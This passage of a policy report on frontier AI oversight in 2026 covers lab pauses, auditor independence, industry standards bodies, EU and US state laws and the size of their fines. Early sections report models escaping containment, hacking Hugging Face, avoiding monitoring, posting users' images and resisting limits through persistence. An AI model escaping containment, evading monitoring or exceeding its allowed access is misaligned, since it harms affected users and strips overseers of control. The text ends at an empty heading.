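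It is hard to tell how much OpenAI lost by pausing in August. The company wrote of "great cost and delays", but only some of its training stopped, and GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for the model was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. When computers are that scarce, and if the same ones can be used for training and for serving customers, a company that trains less may be able to serve more paying customers. This would offset part of the loss, but not the risk that a rival's next model would be better.

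The new rules soon faced a test on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that day and did not resume until 1 October. The quick pause suggests that the company had learned from its mistake in June, but its defences still had serious weaknesses. The kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

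During the same pause, on 28 September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which made unauthorised behaviour harder to prevent. The delay came on the eve of OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, when a new model would have been especially useful. But it came a day before technology executives met Trump, and after a week of embarrassing disclosures, so we can't tell how much of the decision was due to the researchers' concerns and how much to the pressure.

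On the day of that delay, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases are structured arguments backed by evidence, and OpenAI called them an aspiration it was still working towards.

### What tens of thousands of incidents mean

The incidents disclosed that September were a small part of the total. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some models had tried to escape their test environments or avoid monitoring. Others had acted in the outside world, including OpenAI agents that had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

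The alarming total is a poor measure of danger because it combines successful and failed attempts, and most of the incidents have caused no known harm. In some tests, the companies deliberately tempted a model to misbehave. Anthropic reported, for instance, that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. A company that tests more or checks its results more carefully will also find more incidents than a careless competitor, so a regulator that punished companies for high totals would give them a reason to stop looking.

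Anthropic's and Meta's models had also hacked real systems during tests, so the weakness behind the Hugging Face break-in was not confined to OpenAI. Some people at OpenAI told Mills that they saw the break-in as a one-off that better controls should make less likely to recur, and they may be right that it was unusually severe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic, blamed OpenAI for poor security and sloppy training but thought the other companies were not much better.

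### Employees who objected

Employees can see decisions that the public can't, which makes their dissent valuable evidence. They may lack the whole picture or have other grievances, so their dissent is not always right, but by September it was widespread. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) described a resignation at Anthropic and interviewed researchers who thought the leading companies were too focused on racing each other while safety fell behind.

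On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

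Outsiders don't have the evidence to settle this. A company has good reason to control sensitive information, since details of its defences could help an attacker. An employee can also break a sensible rule for honourable reasons. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may conclude that speaking frankly to evaluators is risky. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

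Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

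A company that keeps a powerful model to itself loses sales, but it sacrifices less than it seems to because it can still use the model to write software and speed up its research. Holding the model back protects the public from criminals who would have bought access, while leaving the company's leaders and staff with an ability that nobody else has. If the model is dangerous mainly because its makers can't control it, they would have to stop using or training it, which would be a much larger sacrifice.

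A more public protest came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

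The signers' main complaint was that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to withdraw its promise to pause. Anthropic's usual argument against pausing on its own is coherent, but it can justify almost any decision to continue, so outsiders need to know what evidence would persuade the company to stop. The statement adds no new evidence about Anthropic's conduct, but it does show that many informed people are no longer convinced by the company's reputation for caution.

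### Correcting themselves or reacting to exposure

People who trust the companies can point out that the companies changed their behaviour faster than a legislature could have made them. Critics can reply that most of the changes came after someone had been harmed or the public had found out.

| Act of caution | What came before it | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April | Its own tests of the model | Public sales of its best model |
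| OpenAI's first pause, announced in August | The Hugging Face break-in and tests of Astra | Two weeks of some training, and a longer delay to its largest run |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | A research model's escape | 11 days of its most advanced training |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Researchers' concerns, after a week of bad publicity | A timely launch |
| Moonshot removes cyberattack material, October | Concern about misuse | 9.5 points on a hacking test |

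The critics are right about OpenAI's August reforms. The company had the monitoring tools and the warnings before July, but extended the tools to these tests only after another company had been harmed. But Anthropic and Moonshot acted before any known harm from the models in question, so companies do sometimes act in advance.

A better explanation may be that companies take more care over what they release than over what they do internally. Customers, journalists and competitors can see a released model, and the company knows they will blame it if something goes wrong, but few outsiders can see an internal test. This explanation fits OpenAI's decision to protect its public products better than its own experiments. It also suggests that voluntary rules will work better against criminals who use a public model than against insiders, thieves or executives who misuse an unreleased one.

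Five cases are too few to prove this, and they aren't a fair sample, because outsiders seldom hear about a risk that a company quietly avoided. Suppose a company faces 100 hard decisions and gets 90 right. If the public learns of every mistake but only one in ten of the good decisions, it sees ten failures and nine successes, and the company looks reckless. A worse company that gets only 50 right could look admirable if it announces all of them and hides nine in ten of its mistakes, because the public would then see 50 successes and five failures.

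Either distortion is possible here. OpenAI might never have found its models' attack on Hugging Face if the attack had done less damage, and the public might never have heard of it if OpenAI had been the only victim. An engineer who cancelled a dangerous test in March would also have made no news. An outsider would need to see every alarm that staff overruled and every launch they delayed to tell the two kinds of company apart, including the ones the company would rather not discuss.

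## Deciding whether outside checks are independent

An outside auditor could see the overruled alarms and delayed launches that a company would rather not discuss, if the company or the law gave it access. The public would then have to trust the auditor to report honestly. Before relying on an audit, a reader should ask who chose and paid the auditor, because a client that can replace its auditor can punish it for bad news. The reader should also ask what the auditor could see, because someone who tests only the public version of a model can say little about how well the company guards the next one.

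If the company wrote the standard it is audited against, a favourable report may mean only that the company did what it said it would do. If the auditor needs the company's permission to publish, the public may see only the good reports. If a bad finding has no required consequences, even an honest audit may change very little.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat required many of its dirtier factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent reports to the state regulator. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the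 numbers.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the regulator at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. Each factory in the new system got a randomly chosen auditor, whom it could not refuse. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, regardless of the findings. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

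Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

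The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory or having its electricity cut off, for those far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory can bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the readings, and a reputation for leniency still brings in work if factories choose their auditors, even with occasional checks. Repeating a random fifth of visits is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because an auditor who falsifies the results of ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated.

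### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous, and an agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank hired it. The agencies also explained enough of their methods for bankers to design securities that just qualified for the top rating.

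Investors relied on these ratings, and regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. When house prices fell, many of the ratings proved wrong at the same time. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's, one of the main agencies, gave its top rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded, according to the US commission that investigated the crisis. A bad rating that every bank relies on can help to destabilise an economy, which is a much wider harm than a bad audit of one factory does to its neighbours.

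Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to credit rating agencies' conflict of interest. In the first, staff who monitored securities after their sale judged them more accurately than colleagues on the business side of the same agency, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The second compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency probably had the most business at stake.

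Besides the problem of payment, the agencies relied on data from years in which US house prices had not fallen everywhere at the same time. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake.

### How far these cases apply to AI

The conflict of interest applies directly to AI auditors, and could be worse for them. A Gujarat auditor who lost one factory as a client could look for work at hundreds of others. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, so an AI auditor that upsets one of them may lose a sixth of its likely market. But few evaluators have the skills to test a frontier model, so a developer can't easily replace a good one.

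Repeating the checks should work fairly well, because a second evaluator can run the same test on a stored copy of the same model, whereas the water leaving a factory changes from day to day. Deciding what to test is harder. The Gujarat auditors measured known pollutants against legal limits, but no law limits how much a model may help a hacker. AI evaluators are more like the rating agencies, because they try to predict rare disasters with methods that have a short record. A developer that knows the test questions can also train its model to pass, much as bankers built securities to suit the agencies' methods.

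The fall in pollution is the hardest result to apply to AI audits. Duflo and colleagues presume that factories cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. Without a regulator that would act on its findings, an honest AI audit might improve public knowledge but not companies' behavior.

### Who checks AI companies now

Government institutes don't depend on developers for their income. The UK's AISI could publish its alarming results on OpenAI's models without worrying about losing a customer, though it has mostly relied on companies agreeing to let it test their models. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the director of AISI's US counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once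 worked for Anthropic. That avoided one conflict of interest, but many of the people best able to inspect these models have worked for the companies that build them.

Independence from companies also doesn't guarantee openness. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework the government uses to review frontier models. While the framework stays confidential, outsiders can't tell what standard a model has met.

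Private evaluators include METR and Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deception in AI systems. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free use of their models. In October 2026 METR published serious weaknesses it had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring after the company gave testers deep access. But companies still decide how much outsiders can examine, as OpenAI did when it limited the outside review of the Hugging Face incident to one week. Evaluators also need company staff to speak frankly, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have discouraged this.

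Some proposals would give evaluators a permanent place inside the companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Amodei wants outside teams to have "employee-like access" so they can verify that developers keep their safety commitments. Permanent evaluators would be much harder to mislead than a team that visits for a fortnight, but they might come to share the company's outlook, as auditors who work closely with a client sometimes do. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the right incentives can counteract this, so an outside body should decide the evaluators' pay and next posting.

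Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. They also have an incentive to exaggerate what they find, and their staff would learn things that could help them compete.

Accounting and security firms are entering the market too. The security firm Irregular has already tested GPT-6 Astra. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, written for the accounting firm EY, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) advise company directors on overseeing AI more actively. The main US accountants' association and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now sell a joint service that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Accountants know how to check whether a company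 follows its own procedures, but they may need help judging whether a model can hack into a bank.

### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026) objects in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the White House Accord calls for outside assessment but does not define who is qualified to do it, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An assessor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave the largest risks out of its report.

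Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind and could gain from stricter requirements. Her objection shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, since anyone can check it against a one-page document, but her remedies need careful scrutiny. They include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of the assessors' work. If the qualifications favoured established assurance firms, they could exclude small technical groups such as METR. Desai says that both assurance and technical expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

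| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Credit ratings before 2008 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | The factory | A lottery chooses and a central fund pays | The bank selling the security | The developer |
| What the auditor sees | Emissions, on dates arranged in advance | The same | Mostly what the bank supplies | Whatever the developer and auditor agree |
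| Standard | Legal pollution limits | The same | The agency's own methods | No shared standard |
| Who gets the report | The factory and the regulator | The same | Investors | A committee of the developer's board |
| After a bad finding | Possible closure, but the regulator distrusts the reports | Possible closure | The bank can try another agency | The directors decide |

The accord resembles the two failed arrangements in how the auditor is chosen. It is weaker than both in one respect, because an AI auditor's findings may go no further than the developer's board, whereas investors saw the credit ratings and Gujarat's regulator received the pollution reports. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants shared ways of measuring risk, ways to tell outsiders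 about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems testers find.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

A shared body could supply much of what the accord leaves out. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, using FINRA, the federally supervised brokers' regulator, as his model. AI companies would provide most of its funding. The body would set thresholds on a group of tests, and any model that exceeded them would count as frontier, whether open or closed and wherever it came from. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

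Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

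The plan appealed to people who rarely agree about regulation. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". David Sacks thought it had merit and preferred it to direct federal regulation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted outside tests before release and a body able to restrict models it judged too dangerous. But Amodei wanted a government agency like the FAA to be able to block unsafe models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory.

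Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body of their own before Amodei called publicly for joint testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), so Meta may not join.

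The federal half of the plan then stalled. Bloomberg had reported in July that the administration was considering a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, but a draft executive order failed to win enough internal support, according to Stan. The three companies went ahead anyway with their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. When the plan became public in late September, nobody had said how the body would enforce its rules.

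### Expertise and the fear of capture

An industry-founded body could start work without waiting for Congress, pay more than a government laboratory and change its tests as models improved. It could also write one standard for every auditor, which would solve the problem that Desai identified. If it assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent a second team to repeat some of their tests, it would reproduce most of the Gujarat reform. Competitors might welcome this, since each would know that the others had not picked a lenient auditor.

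Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, makes the fullest case for such a body, but insists on government supervision. Congress would require every large developer to join the body and would create an agency to supervise it. Small changes to the tests could take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them later. Larger changes would need the agency's approval after public comment. If a developer released a model without completing the required tests, the body could fine the developer or suspend the model. If the body did nothing, the agency could sue.

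Thomas accepts that companies might capture the body, but replies that they already influence AI policy through lobbying the public can't see, and that a formal process would at least give outsiders a chance to object. He also thinks a dozen developers would be easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000 firms. These are good arguments for a supervised body, but weak ones for the unsupervised body the companies are planning.

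Critics of Hassabis's plan say companies could gain control of the standards body by funding it and, at first, helping to write its tests. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a commentator's blog post, objects that developers would be helping to design their own exam. Hassabis wants their help because few people elsewhere know enough to write good tests. He wants the body eventually to produce tests that developers have not seen, though he gives no date. The body would also need a great deal of computing power, and Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, notes that Hassabis expects the private sector to provide most of it, along with most of the technical staff.

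Supervision and an independent board would not remove the danger. FINRA has both, yet a former head of its enforcement department said that some large brokers find its fines cheaper than compliance, according to Kahn. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that whether a similar regulator for AI is effective will depend on how it is designed.

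Funding is one of those choices. If one of FINRA's 3,000 members stopped paying, its budget would barely change. If three AI companies split the cost of a new body equally and one left after a bad result, the body would lose a third of its budget. The founders could prevent this by paying several years' fees in advance and giving up any right to a refund. New York's attorney general used a similar idea in 2008, when he got the rating agencies to agree that banks would pay them upfront for their ratings.

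## Weighing laws against voluntary rules

Laws apply even to developers that avoid an industry body's rules by refusing to join it. In December 2026 frontier developers had to obey laws in the European Union and California, and a third was about to take effect in New York. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and the Trump administration was supervising the companies through requests, threats and occasional orders.

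### The laws developers must obey

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large frontier developers, on a similar definition |
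| Main duties | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the most powerful, also assess and reduce risks and report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
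| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcement | Formal questions to more than 30 companies, but no publicly known fine | No publicly known fine | None yet possible |

The EU's law reaches furthest. It imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk", a term it uses more broadly than bankers do. The European Commission includes cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The law therefore covers mass manipulation, which OpenAI no longer tracks under its own framework.

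Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Klarvo, which sells compliance services, counts 26 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But a company that stays out must comply another way, as the lawyer Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This is co-regulation, and it avoids the weakness that let Twitter leave the EU's disinformation code.

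Since August the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks. The EU postponed other parts of the Act, but this did not affect these powers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

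The Commission has not yet gone that far. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacking, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered it. One difficulty is that the duties apply to models a company puts on the EU market, while OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. It also describes an open letter warning that the hardest duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to verify. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a group behind the letter, wants at least 160 staff supervising these models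 by 2030.

California law makes some voluntary promises enforceable. The state can fine a large developer that fails "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, Public.law). But the company writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes the change within 30 days. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of a sentence it had written, saying the framework did not require the safeguards in that case.

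SB 53 also has gaps in how it covers misuse. It treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step may not count. Developers must report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Legislators amended the bill to limit some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm and to cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The public cannot request the incident reports and will see only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027.

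New York's legislators originally passed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these maximums down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the act in December 2025. The act creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. That could help with the attacks on finance that worry central banks most. But the federal government is hostile to state laws. The Justice Department has already joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

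### Whether the fines would change a company's choice

In a securities filing, Anthropic disclosed revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day.

| Largest fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, based on 2025 revenue | About $170 million | 22 hours |
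| EU, based on revenue at the latest pace | About $2 billion | 11 days |

The two EU figures differ so much because the Act bases the fine on the previous financial year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion annualized, and 3% of that is $168 million. A year later, annualized revenue was $68 billion, and 3% of that is $2.04 billion. The law is therefore weakest when a company is growing fast and has the most reason to hurry.

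Suppose Anthropic finds a problem with a new model, and fixing it would delay the launch by two weeks and cost 5% of its revenue for that period, or about $130 million. Launching anyway would save the company money unless the expected fine is larger than that. A single $1 million fine can't deter it, even if certain. The $2 billion fine deters it if the chance of paying is above about 6%, but the $168 million fine does so only if the chance is above 77%. The outcome of the two-company game also depended on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it.

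The power to take a model off the market may matter more than any fine, because a company can't treat a ban as an ordinary business expense. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, which is only an assumption, 55 days of a complete ban there would cost it as much as the $2 billion fine. The Commission would hesitate, though, to cut off hospitals and businesses that use the model.

California's law probably works mainly by making companies' conduct more visible. Employees who report violations are legally protected, and a false statement about safety can damage a company's standing with customers and investors. These pressures are real but hard to measure, and they depend on someone noticing the violation or false statement.

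### A voluntary programme that resembles a licence

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the testing covers. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence.

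Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI could launch the model widely only after the administration approved in July.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system. He argues more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a programme stops being voluntary once the government has punished one company and the others have seen it. A developer with a new model has to ask what officials want, wait for an answer, and expect trouble if it goes ahead without one, which in practice is how a licence works. Conner's think tank leans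 towards the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion.

The comparison is limited because the export order applied to one company for 19 days, and nobody knows what would happen to a developer that declined a request. The order's legal basis also looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules cover the release of technology to foreigners, but a chatbot user never sees the model's weights or code. Officials could respond that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of the chatbot's replies. The essay finds this unconvincing because the department has previously said that potential access is not a release. A customer of the models sued over the order on 23 June.

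Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory scheme with no statute behind it. They might, but only if someone sues. A company may be reluctant to do so, because a lawsuit can take longer than the few months in which its model is the best on the market, and it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release.

Conner accepts that another administration might have restricted the same models, but he objects to the secrecy and the lack of court review. He points out that because the government finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, officials could in theory give early access to one political party and not the other. He has no evidence that they have done this. Still, the possibility is a reason why someone who distrusts AI companies might also want a law, since a statute could limit what officials may demand as well as what companies may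 release. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-era regulation.

### Investigators and plaintiffs

The Federal Trade Commission can enforce some voluntary promises without a new law, because it may act against companies that deceive consumers. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

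The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A broken AI promise could therefore eventually become very expensive, but only if the promise was clear enough to show that the company broke it, and the company then violated the resulting order. The commission's chairman also helps lead Trump's AI task force, which lets him press companies in private while his agency investigates them.

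Private lawsuits could make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Duball reports that a non-profit legal group and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action in a San Francisco court over the Hugging Face break-in, accusing OpenAI of violating California's anti-hacking law. The plaintiffs couldn't sue under SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can enforce its penalties. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because nobody is sure which laws apply. If the plaintiffs win, every developer will have to take the cost of such break-ins into account. But a victory would help less against misuse, because courts are likely to blame the criminal first.

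### The bills in Congress and the money around them

| Proposal in 2026 | What it would do | Who backs it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Audit four leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Draft published in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with stricter rules for larger developers | Obernolte, Trahan and Scott Franklin (Republican) | Introduced on 23 July |
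| Safety-review bill | Require a safety review of advanced AI | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Blocked on 29 September |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Create a permanent AI Safety Board | Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner (Democrats) | Introduced on 24 September |
| Anthropic's draft | Use outside evaluators and let the government block a model through a court | Anthropic | Leaked on 16 October |

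The hardest bargaining is over state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes opposition to the Great American AI Act from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. A safety group also thought the bill did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and his colleagues then moved the rules for frontier developers into the separate FRONTIER Act, which would still set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). If Congress replaced SB 53 with a weaker law, developers could have fewer duties than they do now.

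Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill in mid-September, amid alarm over rogue agents (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Opponents blocked it on the day Trump and the six companies announced the White House Accord. Schatz and Warner's bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The maximum fine for a violation lasting 30 days would be $7.5 million, or about an hour of Anthropic's earnings.

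Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would have required the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model. It would also have overridden some state laws and let evaluators work without a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company had a legitimate reason to want a court hearing, which would protect developers from the kind of order it received in June, but proving that a disaster is imminent is very hard when the evidence is a test result.

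Companies have also shaped the existing rules. A May draft of Trump's order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The final figure was 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). But the industry is divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, while much of Silicon Valley opposed it. Leading the Future, the industry's political fund, whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million and chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

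Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of these bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. All of them expire when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump opposes federal legislation, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each.

### What regulation can cost

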